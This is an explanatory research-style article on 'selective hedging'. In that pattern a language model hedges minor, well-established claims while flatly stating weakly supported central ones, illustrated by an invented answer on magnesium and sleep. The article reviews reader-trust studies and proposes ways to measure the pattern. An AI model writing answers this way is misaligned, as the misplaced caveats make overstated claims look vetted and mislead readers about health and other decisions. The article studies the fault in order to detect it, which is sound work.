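# Selective hedging in language models: caveats on minor claims, certainty on central ones

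## What selective hedging is, and how it differs from ordinary overconfidence

A language model hedges selectively when it puts cautious words like "may" or "possibly" on minor points but flatly states the claims the reader came for, even though the evidence for those claims is too weak to justify such certainty. Researchers studying overconfidence have mostly examined whether a model sounds surer of an answer than its accuracy warrants. Selective hedging concerns how confidence varies within a single answer. How common it is in current models remains an open question.

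The following example is invented. Someone asks a model, "Will magnesium help me fall asleep?", and gets this answer, with numbers added to identify the claims:

> Yes. (1) Magnesium shortens the time it takes to fall asleep, and (2) it improves sleep quality. (3) Nuts and leafy greens may be good sources of it. (4) Large doses might cause diarrhoea. (5) Magnesium appears to play a part in muscle function. (6) Supplements are possibly risky for people with kidney disease.

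The four hedged claims (3 to 6) are about as settled as claims about nutrition get, though hedging four of the six claims makes the answer look careful at a glance. *Magnesium* (Sankararaman, Memel and colleagues, 2026), a review of the mineral's health effects, lists leafy vegetables and nuts among its rich sources and names diarrhoea or stomach upset as the most common side effect at high oral doses. Manufacturers sell several magnesium salts as laxatives for this reason. The review also describes how magnesium helps regulate muscle. Readers with kidney disease most need a clear warning, but the invented answer tells them only that magnesium is "possibly risky". The review explains that the kidneys are the main route by which magnesium leaves the body, and that a build-up can in severe cases end in cardiac arrest.

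The evidence on sleep is much thinner. Mah and Pitre (2021), in *Oral magnesium supplementation for insomnia in older adults*, found three randomised trials with a total of 151 participants. Only two of the trials, with 55 participants in total, provided data on how long people took to fall asleep. People on magnesium fell asleep about 17 minutes sooner than people on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 27 minutes. Mah and Pitre graded the certainty as low because the trials were small and had serious weaknesses of method. The true effect may therefore differ substantially from the estimate, which supports claim 1 less well than it appears to when taken alone. The participants were also older adults, and the person asking may be much younger.

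Claim 2 is no better supported. Schuster, Cycelskij and colleagues (2025), in *Magnesium Bisglycinate Supplementation in Healthy Adults Reporting Poor Sleep*, randomised 155 adults to 250 mg of magnesium a day or a placebo for four weeks. Scores on a 28-point insomnia questionnaire fell by 3.9 points with magnesium and by 2.3 with placebo, a difference that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049) and that the paper describes as small. When participants rated their sleep quality from 0 to 10, the groups did not differ significantly. In one of the older trials that Mah and Pitre reviewed, the placebo group improved slightly more than the magnesium group on a standard sleep-quality questionnaire.

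Magnesium may help with sleep, but nobody can yet say flatly that it does. NCCIH, a US government health centre, takes that view in *In the News Magnesium Supplements for Sleep Disorders*. This was still the case in October 2026, when Nicolle (2026), in *Magnesium and sleep*, reported on a systematic review that found the trial evidence inconsistent and of low certainty. A fair answer would hedge claims 1 and 2 and state claims 3 to 6 plainly.

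### The terms of the definition

A *hedge* is wording that lowers a speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "may", "probably" or "I think". A *core claim* answers the question asked or is needed for the answer's conclusion to hold. Claim 1 is core because it answers the question directly, and claim 2 is core because it gives the other reason for the "Yes". A *peripheral claim* could be wrong or missing without changing the conclusion. If nuts contained no magnesium, the advice about supplements and sleep would not change.

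*Expressed confidence* is how confident a claim would sound to a reader, on a scale from 0 to 1. *MetaFaith* (2025) uses a similar scale called "decisiveness", with 0 for hesitant or non-committal language and 1 for language that leaves no room for doubt. A sentence can score high without a word like "certainly". For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five people rated sample sentences from 0 to 100. One that opened with "If I recall correctly, it might have been" averaged 55, and one that opened with "I'm positive" averaged 90. A statement that two people first met in South Carolina, with no marker of confidence or doubt, averaged about 78. One sentence rated by five people can't establish a rule, but it illustrates how claims 1 and 2 can sound confident merely because they lack a hedge.

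Such figures are less precise than they look. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, argue that people read a hedge as a range of probabilities rather than a single value. The researchers asked raters for a lower and an upper bound on how likely a model seemed to think its answer was to be correct, and English-speaking raters gave bounds about 23 percentage points apart on average.

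*Evidence strength* is how well the available evidence supports a claim, regardless of what the model says or believes. It can differ from *intrinsic confidence*, which is how sure the model itself is, usually measured by agreement among repeated samples. Suppose a model had been trained on thousands of supplement advertisements and gave the same answer about magnesium every time anyone asked. Its intrinsic confidence would be high by that measure, but the evidence would still consist of a few small trials.

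*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often, or how well, claims made with that confidence turn out to be supported. If a well-calibrated model states a hundred claims with a confidence of 0.8, about eighty of them should hold up.

Selective hedging is stating central claims more confidently than their evidence allows while hedging peripheral claims in the same answer. The peripheral claims in the magnesium answer are well established, but they don't have to be. If claims 3 to 6 were doubtful, their hedges would be correct and only claims 1 and 2 would be miscalibrated, but the answer would still be a milder case of selective hedging. Comparing expressed confidence with evidence strength for each claim gives a numerical measure of the mismatch.

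### Four patterns that are easy to confuse with it

Ordinary overconfidence is the best studied of the problems related to selective hedging. In its simplest form, the model hedges nothing: "Magnesium shortens the time it takes to fall asleep, and nuts and leafy greens are good sources of it." The claim about sleep is as overstated as before, but the claim about food is now stated with the right confidence. Because the answer no longer looks cautious, a wary reader has no reason to think that someone has already separated the firm claims from the shaky ones.

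*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. The models hedged more often when wrong than when right (24.7% against 11.1%), so their hedges carried some information, but they were of little practical use. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged ones 40.2%. The wording scored 0.56 for telling right answers from wrong ones, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. These figures can't show whether the models hedged selectively, because each answer had a single label that didn't record which claims were hedged.

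At the other extreme, a model can hedge everything: "Magnesium may shorten the time it takes to fall asleep, and nuts and leafy greens may be good sources of it." Claim 1 now has the caution it needs, but both claims carry the same "may", so the reader cannot tell that the effect on sleep is uncertain and the food sources are well established. This makes the answer nearly useless for deciding anything, although it is safe to write.

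A blanket disclaimer is a general caution about the whole answer that does not say which claim is doubtful. An example is "Magnesium shortens the time it takes to fall asleep, but this answer may contain errors, so please consult a doctor." The warning applies equally to claim 1 and claim 3, so it does not show which is better supported. An answer can also contain both a blanket disclaimer and selective hedging. Adding a disclaimer to the original magnesium answer would make it longer without correcting the selective hedging.

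The remaining pattern is well calibrated, and it is the hardest to tell apart from selective hedging. Suppose the question had been "Can magnesium upset my stomach?" and the answer was "Yes, large doses cause diarrhoea. Magnesium may also shorten the time it takes to fall asleep." As in the original example, the core claim has no caveat and the peripheral claim has one. But this answer is well calibrated, because its core claim is also its best-supported one. Changing the question also made claim 4 core and claim 1 peripheral, though the facts about magnesium are the same.

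This case shows that a program can't reliably detect selective hedging by counting hedges, even if it counts them separately for core and peripheral claims and flags answers that hedge only the peripheral ones. People who write well often lead with what they know best and add less certain points afterwards, so the program would flag many good answers along with the bad ones. Only the evidence distinguishes the two magnesium answers, so the definition has to include evidence, even though this makes the fault much harder to detect. Somebody has to look up the trials, and informed people will sometimes disagree about what the trials show.

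### Hedging in human writing

In *Hedges* (1973), the linguist George Lakoff used the term for "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". He was writing about membership in categories. Most people find a robin a better example of a bird than a chicken, and a chicken a better example than a bat, so Lakoff proposed that a sentence such as "A chicken is a bird" can be true to a degree. Hedges change that degree. Lakoff judged "A chicken is sort of a bird" to be true or close to it, but "A robin is sort of a bird" to be false, because a robin is unquestionably a bird. His list of hedges also includes "very", "technically" and "strictly speaking", which have little to do with a speaker being unsure.

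The later, narrower sense of hedging concerns the writer's commitment to a claim. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, distinguish approximators such as "somewhat" and "about", which weaken the content of a claim, from plausibility shields such as "I think", which express less commitment to it. "Magnesium somewhat shortens the time it takes to fall asleep" describes a smaller effect than claim 1 and is easier to support, but a reader would take the writer to be just as sure of it. "Magnesium may shorten the time" lowers the confidence without changing the size of the effect. For selective hedging, only wording that lowers confidence counts as a hedge.

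Hyland (2005), in *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, studied research articles and found that writers hedge for several reasons. They hedge to be precise, as when a scientist writes that X may cause Y because the link is unproven. They also hedge to limit the damage to their reputation if a claim later proves wrong, and to show deference to the colleagues who will decide whether to accept it. Hyland adds that it is often impossible to attribute a given hedge to a single motive. In 56 articles from eight disciplines, hedges appeared on average 14.6 times per thousand words, or about 85 times per article.

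Hyland found almost three times as many hedges in research articles as in university textbooks from the same three disciplines. Textbook authors mostly arrange knowledge that their field already accepts, so they can state it flatly, while researchers use articles to make new claims that other experts may reject. The new claim is usually central to the article, so one would expect researchers to hedge it and state the accepted background plainly, although Hyland counted hedges by genre and discipline, not by how central each claim was. The magnesium answer reverses this pattern by hedging textbook facts and treating an unsettled research question as settled.

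A human writer would hedge this way to persuade. A writer who wanted to be precise or to protect themselves would instead hedge claims 1 and 2, where they are most likely to be wrong. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that speakers may strengthen a statement to persuade, and an advertiser might well write about magnesium this way. The same paper warns that people may intuitively attribute human motives to language models, when the models' wording may instead reflect biases in their training.

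"Selective" describes where the hedges fall in a text. It does not imply that the model intended to mislead or chose where to hedge. Terranova and colleagues, summarising earlier work, note that models' expressions of confidence are often miscalibrated and do not reliably match their internal confidence. A reader therefore cannot safely infer from a hedge that the model was unsure, or from a flat claim that it was sure. Whether an answer hedges selectively depends on the question, the wording and the evidence, so a reader who has those can decide without taking a view of what went on inside the model.

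## Why misplaced caveats make an answer look rigorous

Most of the claims in the magnesium answer are hedged, so a reader may well conclude that somebody weighed them all. That impression could make the two overstated claims about sleep more believable. The reader could assume that those claims have no hedge because they need none. Caution about small points could also make the reader trust the source more, and preserve that trust if a small point turned out to be wrong. Or the hedges could matter very little, because people tend to believe whatever a model states plainly. Researchers do not appear to have tested these explanations on answers that hedge selectively. The evidence comes from work on news headlines, courtroom witnesses, a puzzle game and chatbots with confidence labels, and it is stronger for some explanations than for others.

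### What readers infer from a missing hedge

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners understand speakers partly by assuming that they cooperate. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the conversation needs, and under his maxim of quality, they should not say things for which they lack adequate evidence. A writer who followed both maxims would not state claim 1, about sleep, without a caveat while doubting it. The reader can't be sure that the writer follows them, but the hedge on nuts and leafy greens looks like evidence that this writer mentions doubts, and so presumably had none about sleep.

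People do seem to reason this way about warning labels on news. Fact-checkers can look at only some of the false stories in circulation, so a headline without a warning may be one that they approved or one that they never saw. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, suspected that some people would assume approval. Their argument rests on Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. Let *p* be a reader's initial belief that a headline is true, and *c* the probability that fact-checkers have looked at it. If the checkers make no mistakes, every true headline stays unlabelled, and a false one stays unlabelled only when nobody has checked it. The probability that an unlabelled headline is true is then

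*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

which is higher than *p* as long as there is some chance of a check and the reader was not already certain. The model in the paper also allows for mistakes by the checkers, and belief in unlabelled headlines still goes up.

In the first of two experiments, 5,271 Americans recruited through the crowdworking site Mechanical Turk rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings, while the other saw the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had introduced after the 2016 election, on six of the twelve false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, labeled false headlines averaged 0.187, against 0.220 for false headlines in the group without warnings. In the group with warnings, unlabeled false headlines averaged 0.229, and true headlines averaged 0.542, up from 0.530 in the group without warnings. This increase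 for unlabeled headlines, called the implied truth effect, was statistically significant (p = 0.001) but tiny, about a third the size of the drop that the warnings caused. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing label meant, 21.5% answered that somebody had checked and verified the headline.

The second experiment used a more obvious label, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture, and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. Without any stamps, they would have shared 29.8% of the false headlines. When twelve of the sixteen false headlines were stamped, they would have shared 16.1% of the stamped ones and 36.2% of the unstamped ones. Participants had good reason to infer that unstamped headlines were more likely to be true, because the researchers had told them that 75% of the headlines had been fact-checked and that those found to be true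 would stay unlabelled. With *c* at 0.75 and *p* at 0.5, the formula gives an unlabelled headline a 0.8 probability of being true. Another group also saw "TRUE" on most of the true headlines, and there the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly. The model predicts the disappearance, because when headlines found to be true are labelled too, an unlabelled headline must be unchecked.

The same arithmetic works for hedges. Suppose a reader thinks that 70% of the claims in a model's answers are sound, and that the model hedges four out of five unsound claims and none of the sound ones. The reader should then be about 92% confident that an unhedged claim is sound. In the magnesium answer, the assumption about hedging is false because the model hedges the well-supported claims, so the reader becomes more confident in the two claims with the least support.

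The analogy between hedges and fact-checkers' labels may not hold, because a model's hedges come from the same source as its unhedged claims. The fact-checkers had no connection with the websites that published the stories, so a label on one headline gave no reason to distrust the next. A reader who notices a hedge about leafy greens may also doubt the model's other claims.

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley studied hedges of this kind in a puzzle game (*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026). A person who can see a target pattern tells an AI model which pieces to place, but only the model can see the pieces. If two pieces fit an instruction such as "place the pink spiral piece", the model may pick the wrong one. The researchers asked 210 people in the UK to judge the model's moves from transcripts of recorded games. The model had picked the right piece only about 36% of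 the time. With its original messages, people accepted 78% of its wrong moves and 79% of its right ones, so they could not tell right moves from wrong ones. When the messages described the chosen piece precisely, acceptance of wrong moves fell to 57%.

Two other groups saw the same descriptions with hedges added to some moves. For one group, the researchers used their knowledge of which moves were wrong to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For the other, they hedged every move where the model's reported uncertainty passed a threshold. Of the moves hedged by this threshold, 69% were wrong, which is barely better than chance because about 64% of all the moves were wrong. The table shows the percentage of moves that people accepted in the experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, comparing the same moves with and without the added hedges.

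| Who or what placed the hedges | Type of move | Descriptions only | Hedges added to some moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who knew the answers | Wrong, hedged | 59 | 34 |
| | Wrong, not hedged | 51 | 37 |
| | Right, not hedged | 79 | 74 |
| The model's own uncertainty | Wrong, hedged | 57 | 41 |
| | Wrong, not hedged | 56 | 62 |
| | Right, hedged | 87 | 49 |
| | Right, not hedged | 69 | 72 |

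The fall from 59% to 34% was statistically significant (p = 0.014). The rise from 56% to 62% was not, though it fits the idea that people read a missing hedge as a sign of safety. With exactly placed hedges, acceptance of the unhedged mistakes instead fell from 51% to 37%. With only 42 people in each group, both of these last two changes are weak evidence. The difference between them may be because people who saw exact hedges could compare the description with the instruction, find that the hedged moves were wrong, and grow warier of the model in general.

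Acceptance of correct moves that were hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%, the largest change in the table. Poelitz and colleagues report no significance test for this figure, and a result from a puzzle may not carry over to health advice. Still, it suggests that the hedge on the kidney warning in claim 6 could itself do harm by leading readers to take the warning less seriously.

Showing uncertainty can also change how much people check a model's answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people difficult medical questions along with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw shading on individual words, and some saw a diagram with one score for the central claim and one for each argument for or against it. Compared with people who saw no scores, those with the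 diagram followed the answer's links on fewer questions (32% against 56%) and searched the web on fewer (25% against 34%). Those with shaded words agreed with the model more often (73% of the time against 67%). None of the displays made people's own answers significantly more accurate.

These results fit the idea that detailed marks of doubt make it look as if somebody has already checked the answer. Villavicencio and colleagues instead suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without leaving the page. The displays also differed in more than their level of detail, since a diagram of arguments, unlike shading, gives the reader extra material to think about.

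*SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a way to score a model's uncertainty phrase by phrase, warns that if uncertain phrases are highlighted, a reader may infer that somebody has checked the rest. This is a conjecture, but the paper supports it by noting that methods that look for disagreement among repeated samples find the least uncertainty where a model makes the same mistake every time. The text without highlights would therefore include the model's most consistent errors.

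### What caution does for a source's credibility

A hedge on a small point can protect a speaker's credibility if the point turns out to be wrong. The best-known evidence comes from *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), by the psychologist Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes the two experiments. In one, 48 students read a courtroom transcript about a theft on a university campus. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted uncertainty, and in half of the transcripts the witness mistakenly placed the thief's departure an hour and a half earlier than the victim did. Students found the confident witness more credible when there was no mistake, but the uncertain witness more credible when there was one. A prosecution witness who was wrong but had admitted uncertainty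 was as likely to bring about a guilty verdict as a confident witness who had made no mistake.

The other experiment comes closer to selective hedging. Two witnesses, one confident and one not, gave conflicting accounts of a car accident, and the 103 participants at first believed the confident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, they found the less confident witness more credible. This peripheral mistake had nothing to do with the accident, yet it changed whom participants believed about the central question. By the same logic, if nuts turned out to contain no magnesium, an answer that said they "may be good sources" would lose less credibility on its claims about sleep than one that said they "are good sources".

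This protection can backfire when readers learn that the confidence was unjustified. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy only until they learn how well a source's confidence matches its record. After that, they favour sources whose confidence was justified. A reader who found out that claim 1 rested on a few small trials should therefore rate the magnesium answer much lower. In the four experiments of *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited informants whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, but children aged five and six did not.

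Even an adult has to discover the error first, and some errors are much easier to discover than others. A reader can check claim 3 against a food table in a minute. Claim 1 is hard for one person to test, because someone who sleeps better after a week of magnesium can't tell whether the tablets helped. So a reader who spot-checks the answer will probably check the hedged claims, find them correct, and think better of the source. This is a guess about readers' habits that the witness studies do not test.

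*We might be wrong* (Collins and Hahn, 2019) tested whether hedging protects speakers who make improbable claims. Some of the claims were softened with phrases such as "I suspect that" or "I might be wrong, but I think". People adjusted their opinion of a speaker according to how likely the claim seemed and, when they learned the outcome, according to whether it was true. Neither kind of hedge clearly protected the speaker, before or after people learned the outcome.

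It is unclear why the two sets of results differ. Tenney's participants read about a lapse in otherwise ordinary testimony, whereas Collins and Hahn chose claims that people already found hard to believe. The witness studies are probably the better guide to selective hedging, since the minor claims in an answer are usually plausible. But the protective effect is less certain than those studies alone suggest.

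### How much people believe by default

A plain statement may be persuasive without hedges around it. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people in the United States to rate factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100, then to rate them again after reading a model's response. The responses had hedged, neutral and emphatic versions with the same content. On average, people moved 10.6 points towards the model's position after a hedged response, 15.6 after a neutral one and 13.2 after an emphatic one. People were also more likely to change sides after a neutral response than after a hedged one, but emphatic responses had no such advantage over hedged ones.

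When the researchers gave the model no instructions about tone, it wrote neutral responses, without words like "might" or "clearly". Claims 1 and 2 are worded the same way. Such wording can sound confident, as section 1 noted, and here it was also the most persuasive, so a model doesn't have to insist on a claim for people to accept it.

Wu and colleagues varied the tone of the whole response, so they did not measure the effect of one unhedged claim among several hedged ones. The factual responses were also always correct, so hedging in those trials could only discourage people from accepting a correct answer. Most participants (94%) reported at least moderate trust in AI, so tone might influence more sceptical readers less.

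A much larger study had similar results. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some of the answers were badly wrong. The incorrect starting dose, for example, was five times the correct one. Yet people rated the accuracy of wrong answers at 3.63 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.78 for right ones.

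Confidence indicators made about as little difference. Among people who saw one, answers marked as high-confidence averaged 3.77 and answers marked as low-confidence averaged 3.62. The low-confidence average was still well above the middle of the scale, which suggests that most of the belief was there before anyone read the label. Participants also rated whether the chatbot had provided enough information to judge the answer's accuracy, and those ratings did not differ significantly between high- and low-confidence answers.

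Participants then learned whether the answer was right. After that, the kind of indicator they had seen no longer mattered, although trust fell further among people who had seen high confidence (by 0.57 points on average, against 0.41). This is roughly what the witness studies would predict. The result also depends heavily on readers finding out whether the answer was right, which rarely happens so quickly outside an experiment.

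Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people, whose reactions show why a confidence label can mislead. One took high confidence to mean the system had already "double-checked", so nobody would need to check again. Others understood a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, or as the share of the answer that was accurate. People may read as much into a missing hedge as they do into an explicit number.

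The medical answers earned less trust than the others. Every medical answer also ended with advice to consult a professional, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that blanket disclaimer from the effect of people's caution about health.

### Whether a hedge lowers trust in everything around it

Selective hedging arguably defeats itself. If any sign of doubt makes people trust the whole answer less, four hedges on minor claims would also lower belief in the two claims about sleep. Readers would then be about as doubtful of those two claims as they should be, although for the wrong reason.

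Some of the evidence already described supports this. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, hedged responses moved people least. When Poelitz and colleagues hedged only wrong moves, the unhedged moves also sounded less confident to participants, falling from 85 to 70 on a 100-point scale for unhedged mistakes and from 89 to 78 for right moves. Research on human speakers is divided. *Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives* (2020) summarises older studies in which extra hedges made witness reports less credible but made journalists and scientists more trustworthy. Readers might judge a chatbot that gives health advice as they would a witness, or as they would a journalist or scientist.

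*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) suggests that the loss of trust from showing uncertainty can be small. In its experiment, 120 people compared the cargo space and length of cars using a search tool built on GPT-3, an early language model. On a comparison where the tool tended to make mistakes, 26% of people chose the right car when they saw plain text. When red highlighting marked the figures in which the model had low confidence, 53% chose the right car, mostly because they searched again. They rated the tool's reliability 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 4.1 without highlighting, a difference that fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). The decision depended on the highlighted figures, so this is about the closest the research comes to testing a hedge on a core claim. The experiment did not test highlighting on figures that didn't matter.

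Much of the evidence that hedges lower trust concerns the hedged statement itself, where we should expect that effect. Selective hedging depends on how hedges affect trust in the unhedged statements nearby, and only two of these studies measured anything comparable. In the large study by Pennycook and colleagues, people believed unlabelled headlines slightly more. In the puzzle game, people accepted unhedged mistakes less often under exact hedging and somewhat more often, though not significantly, when the model's uncertainty determined where the hedges went. Default trust is therefore the best-supported explanation for why people would accept claims 1 and 2. It is still unclear whether the hedges on claims 3 to 6 increase or reduce that trust.

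### An experiment that would tell the explanations apart

None of these studies varied whether the hedged claim was central or minor. The headlines had no common conclusion to support. In the puzzle game, each hedge applied to a whole move, and the chatbot screenshots had one indicator per answer. Villavicencio and colleagues gave the central claim its own score, but they used the model's scores unchanged and did not move the doubt from one claim to another.

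Whether a caveat falls on a minor or a central claim may affect whether readers check it. In interviews for *U-Lens* (2026), a study of how people handle uncertainty in long answers, one participant was content to leave an uncertain point unchecked if it "doesn't significantly affect my understanding of the text". Participants also wanted a system to first show them the parts most worth checking. A hedge on a minor point could therefore make an answer seem careful without prompting readers to check anything.

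One way to test this is to change the question while keeping the text the same, so that different claims become core. For example, a short text could contain two claims about magnesium and sleep and two about magnesium and digestion. Half of the participants would see it as the answer to "Will magnesium help me fall asleep?" and half as the answer to "Can magnesium upset my stomach?" The claims about sleep would be core for the first group and peripheral for the second.

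Each question would have four versions of the answer, with hedges on none of the claims, only the sleep claims, only the digestion claims, or all four claims. Every hedge would be the word "may", and the claims would appear in random order. Participants would rate how likely each claim was to be true and how careful the answer seemed. They could also open a source for any claim, so the researchers could see which claims they chose to check. Finally, the researchers would reveal a mistake in either a core or a peripheral claim and ask for the ratings again.

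The most informative comparison would be between how readers rate an unhedged core claim when the peripheral claims are hedged and how they rate it when nothing is hedged. If the hedges raised belief in the core claim, readers would be drawing the inference that Grice's maxims suggest. If the hedges lowered it, readers would be extending their doubt about the peripheral claims to the core claim. No difference would fit default trust, but it could also mean that two opposite effects had cancelled out. The hedges might also make the answer seem more careful without making it more persuasive, in which case selective hedging would be a less serious problem than it looks. The ratings after the reveal would test credibility, since a mistake in a peripheral claim should reduce trust in the answer less if that claim had been hedged.

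Such an experiment would need about 2,500 people, roughly half as many as took part in the study by Warren and colleagues. Accuracy ratings in that study had a standard deviation of about 0.9 on a five-point scale, equivalent to about 22 points on a scale from 0 to 100. With that much variation, each group would need about 320 people to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five points out of 100 between two groups. There would be eight groups, one for each combination of question and text.

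## Splitting an answer into claims and marking the central ones

To find selective hedging, a tester has to split each answer into claims, decide which ones the answer depends on, and compare them. No published study appears to have rated centrality, expressed confidence and evidence strength on the same claims. The available methods come from research on whether long answers are factually correct, and they need some changes because their designers were not studying hedges.

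### Choosing the questions

A suitable question takes several claims to answer, and the evidence for those claims varies in strength. If everything in the answer is well established, the model cannot overstate a core claim. The set should include questions whose core claim has the weakest support of any claim in the answer, like the one about magnesium and sleep, and questions whose core claim has the strongest, like the one about magnesium and stomach upsets. A model that always states its main point flatly will look well calibrated on the stomach question, and its overconfidence will show only on the sleep question.

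Biographies are common in research on factual accuracy but suit this purpose badly. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) used them in *FActScore* because facts about a person's life are mostly objective and Wikipedia covers them well. They warn that their method does not work for nuanced or debatable facts, the kind that call for hedges. Health and nutrition are better subjects because a single answer can combine textbook physiology with the results of two small trials.

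The prompt should not ask the model to be careful or to say how sure it is, because ordinary users rarely ask for that and the test would then measure how well the model follows instructions about hedging. Asking for a certain length does less harm. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) asked for a paragraph so that even trivia questions got long answers. A model's wording changes from one attempt to the next, so the tester should collect several answers to each question.

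### Splitting the text without losing the hedges

Min and colleagues introduced a procedure that later papers call decompose-then-verify. A person or a model breaks the answer into *atomic facts*, short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and checks each fact against a trusted source. The answer's FActScore is the fraction of its facts that the source supports. In the original experiment, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted the lists of facts. One group of people corrected the lists, and another checked the facts against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about 35 facts in eight sentences, and their average FActScore was 58%.

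About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so judging each sentence as a whole would have hidden many of the errors. A sentence can also mix hedged and unhedged claims. "Magnesium shortens the time it takes to fall asleep and may relax the muscles" states the first effect flatly and hedges the second, so a single confidence rating could not describe both.

How finely to split an answer is less obvious. According to *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024), an atomic claim should be indivisible and verifiable, keep the meaning of the original, and make sense without the surrounding text. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) applies a stricter standard of indivisibility. Drawing on Bertrand Russell's theory of atomic facts, it splits sentences until each piece states one property of a thing or one relation between two things.

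Splitting that finely would fill a hedging test with claims like "magnesium is a mineral", which models state without hedging and nobody disputes. These would count as peripheral claims with almost no confidence gap, and so would hide any over-hedging of other peripheral claims. A more practical rule is to stop splitting when the pieces would carry the same hedge and rest on much the same evidence, so "Nuts and leafy greens may be good sources of it" remains one claim.

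Splitting can also remove the hedges the tester wants to measure. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) found this in a related task, in which memory software rewrites conversations as stored "facts" for an AI agent to use later. In ten constructed cases, two such products turned a tentative remark about someone's promotion into a flat statement every time. A control that stored the remarks word for word always kept the tentative phrasing. A claim splitter might make the same mistake, since it also turns running text into self-contained facts, but the cases were too few and too alike to show how often.

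One safeguard is to have the splitter copy claims word for word. The prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) calls for each claim "exactly as it is written in the answer", even if the claim seems wrong or contradicts another. It also limits the list to ten claims, or to four per sentence if that is fewer. A hedging test should drop this limit, because the list could omit caveats at the end of a long answer.

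Copying doesn't help when the hedge is in its own clause. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) instructs its splitter to preserve the original modality, meaning the wording that shows how certain a statement is. But its software also treats any claim with an adverbial clause as unfinished and cuts it at the clause boundary. "Magnesium shortens the time it takes to fall asleep, although the evidence is weak" would probably be split into a claim about sleep and a separate remark about the evidence. That might not matter for fact-checking, but a hedging test would record the claim as unhedged.

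Testers can catch some of these errors by checking whether the original text guarantees the extracted claim (entailment). *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) reports that 99% of the claims from its extractor, Claimify, passed such a check. The check should reveal a lost hedge, because "may shorten" does not guarantee "shortens", but it would miss an added hedge, because "shortens" does guarantee "may shorten". To catch both, testers need to check entailment in both directions.

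### Deciding which claims a hedge covers

The *scope* of a hedge is the part of the text it makes less certain. In BioScope, a collection of biomedical texts released in 2008, annotators marked the shortest expression that signalled doubt and then the longest grammatical unit it affected. The CoNLL-2010 shared task, a competition for language-processing programs, built on this work. Entrants had to find sentences that expressed uncertainty and, in a separate task, the scope of each hedge. The programs were much better at finding the sentences than the scopes. Current models are presumably better at both, but a person should still check a sample of the scopes a model assigns.

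Grammar often determines which claims a hedge covers. In "Magnesium may shorten the time it takes to fall asleep and improve sleep quality", the word "may" covers both effects. If "improve" becomes "improves", the effect on sleep quality is no longer hedged. When a hedge covers several claims, the tester should attach it to each. A hedge in its own clause, such as "though the evidence for these effects is weak", applies to the claims it refers to. If careful readers disagree about which claims a hedge covers, the tester can score the answer under each reading and see whether the result changes.

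A blanket disclaimer doesn't refer to any particular claim, so the tester should record it once for the whole answer rather than for individual claims. Attaching it to every claim would lower their expressed confidence by about the same amount and leave the difference between core and peripheral claims unchanged.

Some words that look like hedges don't express uncertainty. *Modality and Negation in Event Extraction* (2021) contrasts "It may rain tomorrow", which expresses a possibility, with "You may enter", which gives permission. "You may take magnesium with food" also gives permission, so a program that counted every "may" as a hedge would wrongly mark it as uncertain.

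### Four ways to find the core claims

FActScore gives every fact equal weight, so a wrong answer to the question lowers the score no more than a wrong detail. Wanner and colleagues use the example of a question about how many planets the solar system has. A long answer with the wrong number, nine, can score almost as well as one with the correct number, eight, because most of its other claims are true.

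VITAL is a set of measures that weighs claims by their importance to the question. A model receives the question and the list of claims, ranks the claims by importance, and labels each one "vital", "okay" or "less important". It has to ignore whether the claims are true, so a false claim that directly answers the question still counts as vital. In one example, an answer about who wrote "I Wanna Dance with Somebody" yielded 22 claims. The two that named the songwriters were vital, four were okay and sixteen were less important, including the claim that "I Wanna Dance with Somebody" is a song. VITAL precision is the share of vital claims that the sources support.

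These labels are quick to apply, but they don't quite match the definition of a core claim. The prompt reserves "vital" for claims that directly address the question and "okay" for useful but non-essential support, which leaves no label for essential support. If an answer recommends a supplement based on one trial, the claim about that trial is core even though it doesn't answer the question by itself.

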